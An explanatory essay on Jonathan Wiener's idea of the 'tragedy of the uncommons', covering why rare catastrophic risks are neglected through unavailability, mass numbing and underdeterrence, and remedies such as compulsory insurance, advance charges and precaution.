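# The tragedy of the uncommons: Jonathan Wiener on why rare catastrophes are neglected

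## From shared pastures to rare catastrophes: the origin of the idea, 1968 to 2005

The legal scholar Jonathan B. Wiener uses the phrase "the tragedy of the uncommons" to describe how people misjudge and mismanage rare catastrophic risks, such as a large asteroid strike or an attack with an engineered germ. In *The Tragedy of the Uncommons*, an article in the journal *Global Policy*, Wiener (2016) argues that societies neglect these risks because nobody remembers such a catastrophe, because very large death tolls do not move people, and because penalties after the event do not deter. He thinks that being unable to learn from experience is a better reason for precaution (acting before experience has shown the harm) than scientific uncertainty is. Wiener is a professor of law, environmental policy and public policy at Duke University and, according to his Duke University page, was president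 of the Society for Risk Analysis in 2008. He previously worked on environmental policy at the White House and the Justice Department under the first President Bush and President Clinton. This account of the article is based on its published summary and on Wiener's writings of 2005 and 2020.

### Hardin's pasture

The name "tragedy of the uncommons" plays on *The Tragedy of the Commons*, in which Hardin (1968) asked readers to picture a pasture open to everyone and a herdsman deciding whether to add one more animal. The herdsman keeps all the proceeds from the animal, a gain of nearly +1. The overgrazing it causes harms every user of the pasture, so his own share of the loss is only a fraction of −1. He therefore keeps adding animals, and so does every other herdsman.

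To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose ten herdsmen share the pasture, and an extra cow earns its owner $100 but does $150 of damage to the grass, which costs each of the ten $15. The owner comes out $85 ahead. If all ten add a cow, each earns $100 but bears $150 of damage, leaving him $50 worse off than if nobody had added one. A herdsman who holds back while the other nine add a cow loses $135, so adding one is the better choice whatever his neighbours do. He has reason to add it even if he foresees exactly how the pasture will be ruined.

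Hardin's remedies all change what the herdsman stands to gain. A society can divide the pasture into private property, ration entry to it or tax its use. In the example, a charge of more than $85 a cow would remove the temptation. He called this "mutual coercion, mutually agreed upon", and he thought it especially necessary for air and water, which nobody can fence.

Later scholars found that people escape the trap more often than Hardin allowed. Dietz, Ostrom and Stern (2003), in *The Struggle to Govern the Commons*, judged that he had oversimplified by recognising only private property and central government as solutions and by assuming that users could not devise their own. Elinor Ostrom had spent decades studying communities that did. Lobster fishers in Maine developed formal and informal rules, which they largely obeyed and which shaped the state's regulations. Officials ran Maine's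 fishery for cod-like ground fish from above, using models the fishers did not believe, and it declined. Dietz and colleagues think the lobster rules probably saved the lobster fishery, though they do not credit them with the sharp rise in catches after 1986.

They found that success came more easily where people could monitor the resource cheaply and where conditions changed at a moderate pace. People have also succeeded on a global scale. Before governments signed the Montreal Protocol in 1987, ozone-depleting substances were building up in the atmosphere faster than carbon dioxide. By the early 1990s the increase had slowed, and concentrations then levelled off.

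Warning signs do not guarantee a response. In the 1980s, Canadian officials set generous catch limits for northern cod because they believed the stock was recovering. Inshore fishers, who were catching ever smaller fish, doubted it. The stock collapsed, but anyone could have measured the shrinking fish, and a better-run fishery could have acted on the evidence. Societies can overcome a tragedy of the commons if they learn through experience to act together, according to the summary of Wiener's public lecture in the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk's *The Tragedy of the Uncommons*. Wiener contrasts such problems with the dangers that worry him, which offer no such lessons.

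### The 2005 review

The phrase first appears in Wiener (2005), a joint review in the *Journal of Policy Analysis and Management*. The review covers *Collapse* by the biologist Jared Diamond and *Catastrophe* by Richard Posner, a federal appeals judge and a founder of the law-and-economics movement.

Diamond's book is about the commons. He examines Easter Island, the Anasazi, the Maya, the Viking settlements and other societies that apparently used up what they lived on, and he puts most weight on their failure to respond to environmental damage. Wiener found the cases rich but the sample lopsided, because someone who studies mainly collapses cannot tell which conditions distinguish the societies that collapsed from those that survived. Rising prices, reciprocity, monitoring and sanctions often curb overuse, and he thought the alarmists of the 1970s had erred by leaving these responses out.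 He thought the commons remained a serious threat mainly where scarcity does not raise prices, as with clean air and biodiversity, or where the governing institutions are short-sighted or corrupt.

Posner's subject is different, and Wiener suggested that one could call it the "tragedy of the uncommons". Posner counts as a catastrophe only an event that threatens all human survival or all life on Earth. The influenza of 1918, which killed 20 to 40 million people, does not qualify. He gives particular attention to four dangers:

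- an asteroid large enough to cause a mass extinction;
- abrupt climate change that turns the planet into a hothouse or a snowball;
- a particle-accelerator accident producing a "strangelet", a cluster of quarks that would convert the Earth into a small lump;
- a terrorist attack with a new pathogen against which there is no defence.

Wiener observed that with dangers like these, there may be no gradually worsening scarcity to alert people; "there is only a sudden, rare, annihilating event", which leaves little or no time to respond. Geologists can study the traces of past asteroid impacts and climate shifts, but nobody can study past strangelets.

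Wiener used the phrase once in the review, and tentatively. He did not yet have the three causes of neglect. The claim that people are psychologically and politically disinclined to take such risks seriously was Posner's, and Wiener complicated it by pointing to research by Paul Slovic, Elke Weber and others, who had found that people sometimes neglect routine risks and exaggerate rare, dreaded ones. (Matthew Brown and Brianna Cardiff-Hicks later hit on the same words for something unrelated: Brown and Cardiff-Hicks (2018), in *The Tragedy of the Uncommons*, apply them to the wasteful use of resources that are both short-lived and impossible to replace.)

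Posner's strict threshold is close to what writers now call existential risk, the risk of human extinction or of the permanent loss of humanity's prospects. The second part of that definition makes it broader than Posner's, but Carl Shulman, a researcher on existential risk, and the philosopher Elliott Thornley note in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* that it still excludes disasters from which humanity recovers, even after many millennia. An uncommons risk is one so rare and extreme that society cannot learn to manage it by living through it. The two ideas overlap heavily but are not the same. Survivors of a nuclear war that killed billions might learn a great deal from it, but nobody would choose to learn that way. Wiener (2020), in *Learning to Manage the Multirisk World*, excluded regional and local disasters from uncommons risks because societies can manage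 them with a mixture of prevention and gradual improvement.

### What Posner thought extinction would cost

Posner's argument for acting against these dangers rests on benefit-cost analysis, which compares the expected gains and losses of a policy, usually in money. To include deaths, analysts use surveys, or the extra wages paid for dangerous jobs, to estimate how much people will pay to avoid a small risk of dying. If 10,000 people would each pay $700 to avoid a 1-in-10,000 chance of death, together they would pay $7 million to prevent one expected death. Economists call that sum the value of a statistical life. According to Wiener, the American government applied a value of $7 million to health regulations at the time.

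Posner valued each life at $50,000, on the premise that people would pay almost nothing to avoid a very unlikely event. Wiener objected that economic theory does not support this step, and that Posner knew it. When a small risk becomes a hundred times smaller, people should pay roughly a hundredth as much to avoid it. Someone who would pay $700 to avoid a 1-in-10,000 chance of death should therefore pay about $7 to avoid a one-in-a-million chance, which still values a life at $7 million. If people pay less than this, they may be making a mistake about unlikely events, and a mistake is a poor basis for policy. Posner deliberately kept the low number to show that precautions were worth their cost even if one valued lives very cheaply.

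He then took the 6 billion people alive and added, arbitrarily, another 6 billion for future generations:

$50,000 × 12 billion = $600 trillion.

Wiener set beside this what the government's figure would give for the living alone:

$7 million × 6 billion = $42 quadrillion.

That is seventy times Posner's total, for half as many people. Wiener's estimate also has a weakness, because it values every life on Earth at an American rate even though what people can pay depends on what they earn. He mentions that a global average might be around $1.5 million per life. Using that figure for the 6 billion people gives $9 quadrillion, still fifteen times Posner's total.

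If a danger has a one-in-a-million chance of ending humanity in a given year, the expected loss is $600 million a year on Posner's figure and $42 billion on Wiener's. A risk-neutral society should spend up to that amount each year to remove the danger completely. The smaller sum might pay for a few telescopes and research programmes, while the larger is the annual budget of a large government department.

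Wiener doubted that either sum was adequate, because losing all of humanity seemed to him different in kind from losing many individual people. He borrowed a remark from the economist Michael Toman, who had called a price put on all of nature's services a "serious underestimate of infinity". He also found many of Posner's other inputs crude. Posner called his own estimate of the benefits of accelerator experiments a "wild guess", and he gave no expected loss for abrupt climate change because he could not assign it a probability. Wiener still admired the attempt. Conservatives had often used benefit-cost analysis to strike down regulations, and Posner, a conservative judge, was using it to ask for more of them. Wiener thought the greatest service of both books was to show that sober people could worry about disaster without being cranks.

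### Too many ways for the world to end

Anyone persuaded by this arithmetic has to decide which catastrophes to spend the money on, and Wiener saw no easy way to do it. Posner surveys a long list of catastrophes, and Wiener could point to several other lists, including a magazine article with twenty ways the world could end. People can imagine more disasters as they consider lower probabilities, and the number grows without limit as the probability approaches zero.

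Putting a finite price on extinction makes it possible, at least in principle, to rank the threats. At $600 trillion, a scenario with a one-in-a-billion annual chance carries an expected loss of $600,000 a year, which may be less than the cost of a committee. But a thousand such scenarios, if they are separate, have the same combined expected loss as a single one-in-a-million danger, and nobody knows how many there are. If extinction is infinitely bad, the ranking fails because any probability above zero, multiplied by infinity, gives infinity, so a one-in-a-hundred threat and a one-in-a-trillion threat come out equal.

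Wiener thought that discarding the scenarios that do not seem real risked repeating the error Posner had set out to correct, since people say "not a real risk" about most unlikely events. He did not favor sounding every alarm either. Posner feared that false alarms would lull the public, while Diamond replied that a warning system that never gives a false alarm will miss some real dangers. Wiener's own test was whether the probability times the harm, with something added for aversion to risk, justifies the cost of prevention. This test is sensible, but it depends on the probabilities, which are the numbers people know least about. Wiener added that a precaution against one catastrophe may cause another.

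Even with good probabilities, society cannot judge each precaution separately when it faces several possible catastrophes. Martin and Pindyck (2015) showed in *Averting Catastrophes* that it may be wrong to avert them all even if the benefit of averting each one exceeds the cost.

### Commons and uncommons together

Wiener may not have identified a separate kind of problem. Protection against extinction benefits everyone, including those who contribute nothing, so each country has a reason to leave the work to others. Angle Journal's *Global risk* (2015) makes the standard inference that because risk reduction is a global public good, we should expect too little of it. This is Hardin's reasoning applied to countries that fail to contribute rather than herders who add cows.

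Viscusi and Zeckhauser (2012), in *Addressing Catastrophic Risks*, call a disaster that a group brings on itself a "commons catastrophe". They are optimistic when the parties are alike, because equal herdsmen can agree on equal limits, but pessimistic when the parties differ, because each can make a respectable argument for a rule that suits it. Their main example, climate change, falls on both sides of Wiener's distinction between the commons and the uncommons. Gradual warming is a commons problem with visible symptoms, while abrupt warming is on Posner's list, and the same emissions may cause both.

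They also consider an asteroid on course to hit the Earth. They expect that nations would cooperate wholeheartedly if it were five years away, but would quarrel fiercely over who should pay if it were fifty years away, possibly until it was too late. This is conjecture about how governments would behave, but it is plausible. If it is right, a textbook example of an uncommons risk could become a commons dispute as soon as astronomers detect the asteroid.

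The two tragedies nonetheless have different causes. If a single owner held the pasture, overgrazing would stop because the owner would bear all the damage. Herdsmen sharing the pasture would keep overgrazing even with perfect foresight. A single world government would end the quarrel over the asteroid bill, but it would still have no past extinction to learn from and might never build the telescope. Wiener was also aware of the collective action problem. The reference list of his 2016 article includes *Collective Action to Avoid Catastrophe*, by van Aaken, Antonovics and Barrett, from the same volume of the journal.

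The overlap makes his thesis harder to test, because free riding and misjudgement both predict that countries will spend too little. Precautions that are worth their cost to one country acting alone would help separate the two explanations, and Shulman and Thornley think they have found some. They consider a package of American measures against nuclear war, pandemics and AI disasters, costing under $400 billion over a decade, and assume that it would cut the chance of a catastrophe killing at least 5 billion people by a tenth of a percentage point. Counting only American lives, at $7 million each, and discounting heavily for delay, they value the benefit at $646 billion. If the same reduction cost $1 trillion, it would be too expensive for the United States alone on these assumptions but worthwhile for a coalition, and free riding could explain inaction. Free riding cannot easily explain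 why a country would pass up the cheaper package. The weakest part of the argument is the assumed reduction in risk, which they defend as modest but cannot derive from past catastrophes of this kind, because there have been none. But if they are even roughly right, part of the neglect needs another explanation, and the psychology of rare events is an obvious candidate.

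## Two psychological causes in the 2016 article: no memory and too many victims

In his article, Wiener names two psychological causes of neglect, neither of which depends on free riding, alongside a legal one, underdeterrence. One psychological cause is unavailability: people tend to underrate a danger because no example of it comes to mind. The other is mass numbing, which means that concern doesn't grow in step with the number of victims.

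### Why a quiet record feels safe

Unavailability is the reverse of an idea from the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman. In *Availability*, Tversky and Kahneman (1973) proposed that people judge how common or likely something is by how easily examples come to mind. For example, someone who quickly thinks of several friends who have had a break-in concludes that burglary is common. The shortcut often works, because common events leave more examples to recall. In experiments with 877 people, they found that ease of recall generally tracked real frequency, but that other things also affected it and caused systematic errors. An event that has never happened leaves no examples, so anyone who relies on memory alone will treat it as close to impossible, whatever its real probability.

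Suppose a catastrophe has a 1-in-1,000 chance of happening each year. An official has about a 96% chance (0.999 to the 40th power) of getting through a 40-year career without seeing it, and will probably retire believing that the danger was never serious. But 40 years without the catastrophe are very weak evidence for that belief, because they would be almost as likely if the annual chance were one in a million. A quiet record of that length is good evidence only against more common dangers. If the annual chance were 1 in 10, the catastrophe would fail to occur for 40 years only about 1.5% of the time.

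Asking other people doesn't make up for a lack of personal experience with global catastrophes. A house fire is rare for any one family, but a town has enough of them that everyone knows of one. A global catastrophe happens to everyone or to no one, so a thousand officials who worked during the same forty years have seen no more of them than one official has.

Research on ordinary hazards gives this some support. *Judged Frequency of Lethal Events* (Lichtenstein, Slovic and colleagues, 1978) cites surveys by geographers who found that people misjudge floods, earthquakes, hurricanes and droughts, but judge them better when the last major one was recent.

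### People also exaggerate rare dangers

Lichtenstein and colleagues' own experiments seem to point the other way, and Wiener had acknowledged in his 2005 review that people sometimes exaggerate rare, dreaded risks. In one experiment, the researchers told 40 people, recruited through a student newspaper in Oregon, that motor accidents killed 50,000 Americans a year, and asked them to estimate the deaths from 40 other causes. The participants overestimated deaths from causes that killed fewer than about 800 people a year and underestimated the rest. The typical guess was 379 for botulism, which killed about 2 people a year, and 25,900 for heart disease, which killed 738,000.

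Part of this pattern may come from the method. People who have little idea of a number tend to guess close to any number they already have. When the researchers gave a different group the figure for electrocution, 1,000 deaths, the guesses were lower for 34 of the 41 causes, and the guess for botulism fell to 88. That is still far too high, so the method does not explain the whole pattern.

A more important difference is that botulism and tornadoes kill somebody in most years and get into the newspapers when they do, unlike a rare catastrophe that nobody has lived through. The list did include one cause with no current deaths, smallpox. It had killed nobody in the United States since 1949, yet the two groups typically guessed 88 and 37 deaths a year. Smallpox was a famous killer, but the guesses show that a danger can come to mind even when it is absent from people's own lives. Tversky and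 Kahneman's shortcut also covers events that people can easily imagine, and many people have seen an asteroid destroy a city in a film.

Films may matter less than one would expect. Lichtenstein and colleagues suspected that newspapers distort people's estimates of how common different causes of death are by dwelling on dramatic ones. The Oregon newspaper they examined reported homicides 9.6 times as often as suicides, although suicide killed more people. Pachur (2024), in *The perception of dramatic risks*, reanalysed their data together with later data from Germany and Switzerland. Media coverage favored dramatic deaths in all three countries, but people overestimated those deaths only in the American data. Across the three sets, the evidence was about seven to one against such a distortion. People's estimates followed the deaths they could recall in their own social circles much more closely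 than the deaths they had seen in the media. Pachur studied familiar causes of death, so applying the finding to unprecedented ones is a guess, but it would support Wiener, because people can't recall deaths from a catastrophe that has never happened.

### Reading about a risk and living with it

Research on gambles helps explain when people exaggerate rare events and when they neglect them. *Decisions From Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice* (Hertwig, Barron and colleagues, 2004) distinguished two kinds of decision. In decisions from description, people can read a summary of the risks, such as the leaflet in a box of pills. In decisions from experience, they have only their own past encounters to go on, as when they cross a busy street. According to *Underweighting Rare Events in Experience Based Decisions* (Barron and Ursino, 2013), people give rare events too much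 weight when they decide from description, and behave as if they give them too little when they decide from experience.

For example, people may choose repeatedly between losing 1 point for certain and taking a 1-in-20 chance of losing 20. The average loss is the same either way. At first people tend to accept the certain loss, as if they were buying insurance. After a few rounds with feedback, they come to prefer the gamble.

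Researchers disagree about why. Craig Fox and Liat Hadar suggested that the cause is sampling error, because people who see only a few rounds will often not see the rare event at all. In five rounds of this gamble, 77% of players would see no loss. Barron and Ursino argue that sampling error is not the full explanation. On either view, people would neglect an uncommons risk, because no one has seen an example, but the remedy may differ. Telling people the odds should largely cure the neglect if missing examples are the only cause, but it may not if people discount rare events even after seeing them about as often as the odds imply.

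The distinction makes Wiener's 2005 remark compatible with his 2016 thesis. A person might read an alarming article about engineered germs and then forget about them over years in which nothing happens. The distinction also fits Wiener's suggestion, in the lecture summary from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, that the public tends to worry more than experts about familiar dangers and less than experts about uncommons risks. Asteroid experts spend their working lives with descriptions of impacts, while everyone else has only the experience of not being hit. But the laboratory gambles had known odds and small stakes, whereas nobody knows the odds of human extinction.

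Surveys give no sign that unavailability pushes people's probability estimates towards zero. Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026), in *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*, asked Americans and Chinese how likely humanity was to die out within about a century. The median answer was 5% in the American samples and 15% in the Chinese one. In a separate survey that they cite, 80 experts on extinction gave a median of 6%. The public therefore rates extinction about as likely as the experts do.

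Coleman and colleagues warn that these figures may depend heavily on the wording of the question, and in an earlier survey only 3.1% of people expected extinction within 100 years. Asking the question also describes extinction to people who may otherwise go years without thinking about it. Unavailability is therefore a more convincing explanation of what people fail to think about than of what they believe when asked.

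### One child and many

Mass numbing could keep people from acting even if they took the probability seriously. Wiener wrote in 2020 that extreme risks are too massive to stir public empathy, which people tend to feel for an individual victim. He cited two sets of experiments on charitable giving.

In the earlier set, Small, Loewenstein and Slovic (*Sympathy and callousness*, 2006) paid 121 people at a university in Pennsylvania $5 each to fill in an unrelated survey, then invited them to give some of the money to Save the Children. Some saw a photograph of Rokia, a seven-year-old girl in Mali who faced severe hunger, and read that their money would go to her. Others read that food shortages were affecting more than three million children in Malawi, along with similar figures for other countries. The average gift was $2.83 among those who read about Rokia and $1.17 among those who read the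 figures.

Half the participants first read a short lesson about how people respond more to individuals than to statistics. They gave an average of $1.36 to Rokia and $1.26 to the statistical victims. The lesson narrowed the gap only because people gave less to Rokia. In another experiment, printing the statistics next to Rokia's story cut the average gift to her from $2.38 to $1.43. If the same holds for catastrophes, explaining mass numbing to the public will not make people respond more to large numbers of victims.

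This comparison does not isolate the effect of the number of victims, because Rokia had a name and a face and the millions had neither. In *Compassion Fade*, Västfjäll, Slovic and colleagues (2014) removed this difference by giving every child a name and a photograph. They paid 168 Swedish students 70 kronor each and asked them to give to either one child or two. The students gave an average of 24.5 kronor to one child and 21.5 to two. This small gap is statistically significant by the usual standard only on a one-sided test, which counts only a difference in the predicted direction. In a second experiment, 107 students considered groups of different sizes and gave 24.9 kronor for one child, 23.4 for two and 21.3 for eight. Activity in the muscle that produces a smile was strongest when the students looked at a single child. The researchers concluded that people give less to larger groups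 because they feel less warmth, rather than because they feel more distress.

In a third experiment, which used hypothetical donations, students offered 31.8 kronor for one child and 20.0 for eight unrelated children, but 32.1 when the same eight appeared in one photograph as a family. The drop in giving may come more from the lack of a single thing to care about than from the number of victims.

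### How much of the effect survives

The best-known of these results failed to replicate. According to FORRT's *Sympathy and callousness*, an entry in a public atlas of replications, Maier and colleagues repeated the work of Small and colleagues in 2024 and found no sign that people favor an identified victim. In the original experiment, whether people were shown Rokia or the statistics accounted for about 6% of the variation in gifts. In the replication the figure was zero, and the 95% confidence interval reached only 0.3%. Västfjäll and colleagues compared one named child with several, so the replication does not directly refute their findings. But their samples were modest and consisted of students, and the failure to replicate such a similar experiment is a reason for caution.

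Cases outside the laboratory are more dramatic and harder to interpret. After newspapers printed photographs of Alan Kurdi, a three-year-old Syrian refugee who drowned in 2015, daily gifts to a Swedish Red Cross fund for Syrian refugees rose 55-fold, according to *Brain imaging evidence for why we are numbed by numbers*. The drowning of 700 refugees the following May brought much less coverage and no comparable response from politicians. But there was no such photograph the second time, and the public had already seen months of similar news. Västfjäll and colleagues mention Hurricane Katrina as a counterexample, since it had many victims and Americans still gave more than $4 billion. They point out that television had shown many of those victims individually, and that the damage exceeded $250 billion.

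Mass numbing, as Wiener uses the idea, requires only that concern fails to keep up with the number of victims, so people need not give more to one child than to millions. Those who give the same to both would seem to meet the condition. But equal gifts can also be sensible. Five dollars buys the same amount of food whether one child is hungry or a million are, so a donor who cares equally about every child has no reason to give more when the famine is larger. A programme that prevents a catastrophe, however, protects all the potential victims at once, so its value rises with their number. Experiments on small gifts cannot show whether people would recognise that.

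### Judging the end of humanity

Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019) asked people about extinction directly in *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, using a thought experiment from the philosopher Derek Parfit. They asked people to compare a world with no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80% of humanity, and one that kills everybody. Nearly everyone who ranks them puts them from best to worst in that order. The important question is whether the step from no catastrophe to 80% is worse than the step from 80% to 100%. Parfit thought the second step was much worse, because survivors could rebuild and their descendants might live for a very long time.

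Most people disagreed. Among those who ranked the outcomes as expected, only 23% in a British sample and 19% in an American one thought that the final step was worse. Schubert and colleagues then changed the question for other groups:

| Version of the question | British sample | American sample |
|---|---|---|
| People die | 23% | 19% |
| Zebras die instead of people | 44% | 35% |
| People become sterile instead of dying | 47% | 29% |
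| People die, with a reminder to consider the long term | 50% | 39% |
| People die, but any survivors' descendants enjoy a very long and happy future | 77% | 67% |

*Share who thought the step from 80% to 100% was worse than the step from none to 80%. The American result for sterility did not differ significantly from the first row.*

These answers fit poorly with the idea of mass numbing. The first step kills four times as many people as the second, so anyone who counts deaths will call it worse. Schubert and colleagues think that people concentrate on the immediate deaths because they feel strongly for the victims. The zebra version supports this explanation, because more people noticed what was special about losing the last of the victims when those victims were animals. If they are right, very large numbers of deaths do move people, but people overlook the future. However, a numbed person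 could give the same answer if 80% and 100% both registered as "nearly everyone", so the experiment cannot distinguish numbed people from those who count deaths carefully.

People do say they care about extinction. In another American sample, 78% called human extinction bad, and on average participants thought that reducing the risk should get money ahead of areas such as education and health care. The answers change when people have to weigh extinction against named alternatives. Coleman and colleagues found that 63% of one American sample agreed that preventing extinction should be society's very highest priority. When they asked another sample to rank eight issues, preventing extinction came sixth, behind health care, poverty, education, homelessness, and law and order, and ahead of transport and car crashes.

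They also asked how likely extinction would have to be this century to deserve top priority. The median American answer was 30%, six times what the same people thought the probability was. In a later experiment, some participants first considered a risk to a city of one million people. That comparison lowered the probability they required for human extinction from 20% to 9.5%, so it did make people notice the difference in scale. But it had no detectable effect on how they would divide resources between extinction and other problems. A 10-to-15-minute lesson in multiplying probabilities by consequences did not change people's priorities either.

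This looks more like mass numbing than anything in the charity experiments does, since people can grasp the size of a loss without giving it more priority. But participants may instead think that present suffering has a stronger claim, or doubt that spending more would achieve much. Coleman and colleagues did not measure these beliefs closely enough to rule out either explanation.

### From donors to governments

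Västfjäll and colleagues plausibly assume that public feeling influences policy, but none of these experiments tests that assumption. Government analysts who value each life at $7 million count a million deaths as a million times worse than one, however little anyone feels. Numbness could still matter earlier, when politicians decide which dangers the analysts should study. Slovic worked on both of the studies that Wiener cites. In *If I look at the mass I will never act*, a paper on genocide, he warned that there is no simple answer to why people ignore mass murder.

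A further experiment by Västfjäll and colleagues comes closest in this research to a policy decision. In it, 559 American students imagined sitting on a civil defence committee that had to choose between two plans for dealing with a train leaking poisonous gas. Under the first plan, either 40 or 60 people would die. Under the second, either 150 people or none would die. The two outcomes of each plan were equally likely, so the second plan would kill 25 more people on average. About half the students still chose it, and many said they were attracted by the possibility of no deaths. When the second plan's better outcome was the death of one named engineer instead of no deaths, only 34% chose it.

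The researchers attribute the change to the power of a single identified victim. But the engineer's death also removed the possibility of no deaths, and the study had no version in which one anonymous person dies, so nobody can tell which of the two mattered. If it was the hope of avoiding any deaths, the finding is more relevant to rare catastrophes than the gifts to Rokia are. A government that delays paying for protection takes a similar gamble, though with far better odds of avoiding disaster in any given year.

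## Why penalties fail to deter, and what Wiener proposes instead

Underdeterrence, Wiener's legal cause of neglect, can occur even when everyone judges the risk correctly. Liability and punishment come after the event, so they make people careful only if those people expect to face them. A large enough disaster removes that expectation because it may bankrupt the company responsible or kill the people who run it. In the worst case, there would be no courts left to hear the claims and no voters left to remove the government.

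### What a bankrupt firm has to lose

Suppose a firm worth $10 billion runs a laboratory with a 1-in-1,000 chance each year of causing $10 trillion of harm. The expected harm is $10 billion a year, but the firm can't pay more than it has, so its expected liability is at most $10 million a year. Halving the risk would save society $5 billion a year and the firm at most $5 million. A safety measure that halves the risk at a yearly cost between those two figures would benefit society, but the firm would lose money by adopting it. Higher damages wouldn't change the firm's incentive, because it already stands to lose all $10 billion.

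The managers might still take care for fear of dying themselves, but this incentive is small. Suppose the accident would kill everyone, and the chief executive values her own life at $7 million, the figure American regulators used when Posner was writing. A 1-in-1,000 chance of dying each year would then be equivalent to losing $7,000 a year, and a modest bonus would outweigh it.

Lawyers call an actor "judgment-proof" if it lacks the assets to compensate its victims in full. Trout (2025) writes in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* that studies of environmental liability provide strong evidence that being judgment-proof makes firms less careful.

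Firms may also neglect a rare disaster because it will probably never happen to them. Lipsitch, Evans and Cotton-Barratt (2017), in *Underprotection of Unpredictable Statistical Lives Compared to Predictable Ones*, argue that society usually takes more care to prevent predictable deaths than to prevent the same expected number from an unlikely event. For example, a factory whose fumes kill about 100 people every year has the same expected death toll as a laboratory with a 1-in-1,000 annual chance of killing 100,000. The factory's owner faces claims every year, while the laboratory's owner can economise on safety for a whole career and probably never face one. Lipsitch and colleagues conclude that actors can have rational incentives to treat such risks as less likely than they are, and they see no ethical reason to give the potential victims less protection.

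They also point out that a risk one actor can't predict may be predictable for society. If 1,000 separate laboratories each have a 1-in-1,000 annual chance of a fatal accident, a regulator should expect about one accident a year and can learn from each one, unless the first is so destructive that no one is left to apply the lesson.

### Politicians make the same bet

Elected officials can lose their jobs, even though they don't go bankrupt. Benoît and Dubra (2007), in *The Problem of Prevention*, modelled an official who receives private information about whether the chance of a disaster is high or low. The information is correct if the official is competent and worthless otherwise. Voters can't tell whether an official is competent, so they judge by events. If they take spending on protection as a sign that the official thinks the chance is high, the official looks less competent when no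 disaster happens.

If even the higher probability is below one half over the official's term, an official who cares only about re-election should act as if the risk were low, however much damage the disaster would do. Benoît and Dubra apply this to New Orleans, where people knew before Hurricane Katrina that the levees could not withstand a strong hurricane. Based on the historical record, a Category 5 hurricane had a 2.4% chance of striking in any four-year period. An official who left the levees alone would therefore be very unlikely to face one during a four-year term, but the risk was a bad one for the city to take. Voters could remove this incentive by promising to re-elect officials whatever happened, but then officials would have no reason to find out how large the risk was.

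Real officials care about more than re-election, and the evidence on voters is mixed. Healy and Malhotra (2009), in *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, estimated that a dollar spent on disaster preparedness prevents about $15 of later damage, but they found that American voters rewarded the president's party for spending on relief and not for spending on preparedness. In a newer survey of 3,000 Americans by Nicholas Short, Martin Gilens and Tali Mendelberg, however, 69% preferred prevention and 20% preferred relief, according to Georgia Tech's *Americans Want Disaster Prevention, No Matter Their Political Party* (2026). Most also supported spending more on prevention even if it meant higher taxes.

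Both findings may be right, because voters can favor good levees without noticing, when they vote, whether they have them. Short and colleagues also examined referendums and concluded that people act on these preferences when they vote. But voters in a referendum decide the question directly, which they may not do in an ordinary election. If voters want prevention, officials may be more timid than they need to be, at least about hazards the public already knows about.

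### Making firms pay in advance

If a firm can't pay after a disaster, the government can make it pay beforehand by requiring liability insurance. The insurer charges an annual premium, and it can charge a careful firm less if it can observe how careful the firm is. The law has to require the insurance because a judgment-proof firm gains nothing by insuring against claims it would never pay.

Biological research shows why this might be useful. In 2007, foot-and-mouth disease escaped through badly maintained drains at Pirbright in England. Prosecutors could not show that any particular party had been negligent, so they could not seek damages, and governments, farmers and shoppers bore the cost. *Pricing Externalities to Balance Public Risks and Benefits of Research* (Farquhar, Cotton-Barratt and Snyder-Beattie, 2017) proposes making laboratories that do dangerous experiments liable even when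 they are not negligent, and requiring them to buy insurance. The cost of the risk would then appear in each grant application.

Insurance is limited, however, and Trout puts the most cover any company can buy at about $20 billion. In the earlier example, this would raise the sum at stake from $10 billion to $30 billion, out of $10 trillion of harm. Halving the risk would save the firm and its insurer a combined $15 million a year, still a tiny fraction of the $5 billion it would save society. Unlimited policies would not solve this, because insurers can go bankrupt too. European rules require them to hold enough capital to be 99.5% confident of surviving a year's foreseeable losses, but a 1-in-1,000 catastrophe is rarer than the losses this standard covers. Farquhar and colleagues accept that a global pandemic would cost more than even the companies that insure insurers could pay, and that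 regulators must manage the most extreme risks.

Trout examined whether compulsory insurance would make the developers of the most advanced AI systems more careful. He concluded that companies such as Alphabet and Microsoft could pay a $20 billion claim, but that several start-ups probably could not, given their 2025 finances. To his surprise, he decided that inability to pay was not the industry's main problem. He thinks the race for customers, overconfidence, and the fact that a company's safety research also benefits its rivals matter more. He doubts that Sam Altman of OpenAI or Elon Musk of xAI would act very differently if their companies had to keep $20 billion in cash.

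He still favors compulsory insurance, because a specialized insurer could inspect the companies and pay for research they all need. His model is American Nuclear Insurers, which employs nuclear engineers, inspects power plants and bases premiums partly on what it finds. Trout works for a company that insures AI, though it did not fund the study.

Trout's $20 billion test shows how much insurance could add to a company's incentives, but it doesn't show that the largest companies have enough to lose. A company that can pay $20 billion still can't pay for $10 trillion of harm. Trout accepts that nobody can sell commercial insurance against human extinction. He expects precautions against smaller AI catastrophes to reduce the risk of extinction too, which is plausible where the two have the same causes.

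A government could avoid the ceiling by charging for the risk itself. Farquhar and colleagues suggest, as an alternative to insurance, that official assessors estimate the expected harm from each project and that its funders pay that sum in advance. Trout similarly suggests that the state charge premiums for disasters that no private insurer will cover. Charging in advance can restore the incentive to take care, but only if somebody can estimate the probability of disaster. The firm in the example would owe about $10 billion a year, its entire worth, so it would have to make the laboratory far safer or close it. That is the right result if the chance of disaster is 1 in 1,000. If it is one in a million, the correct charge is $10 million, and the government may have closed a useful laboratory by mistake.

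### When society cannot learn by experience

Wiener's main remedy is precaution, because society cannot learn by experience from a catastrophe that destroys it. Supporters of the precautionary principle usually give a different reason, which is that governments should not wait for scientific certainty before acting against a serious threat. The effects of a new pesticide may be very uncertain, but a government can allow it in one region, watch what happens and withdraw it if necessary. Scientists have a better idea of how often large asteroids strike, but a civilisation destroyed by one could not do better next time. Governments would therefore be more cautious about the pesticide if they were guided by uncertainty, and more cautious about the asteroid if they followed Wiener.

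For lesser disasters, Wiener prefers adaptive regulation, in which the government plans from the start to revise its rules as evidence comes in. He gave several examples in 2020. American regulators already review some important standards every five or ten years. A licensing agency can allow a new drug or vehicle for a small group first and widen access with experience. Safety boards can investigate crises and near misses. As a study of this kind of learning, he cited *Policy Shock* (2017), a volume he edited with three colleagues on how governments adjust regulation after oil spills, nuclear accidents and financial crises.

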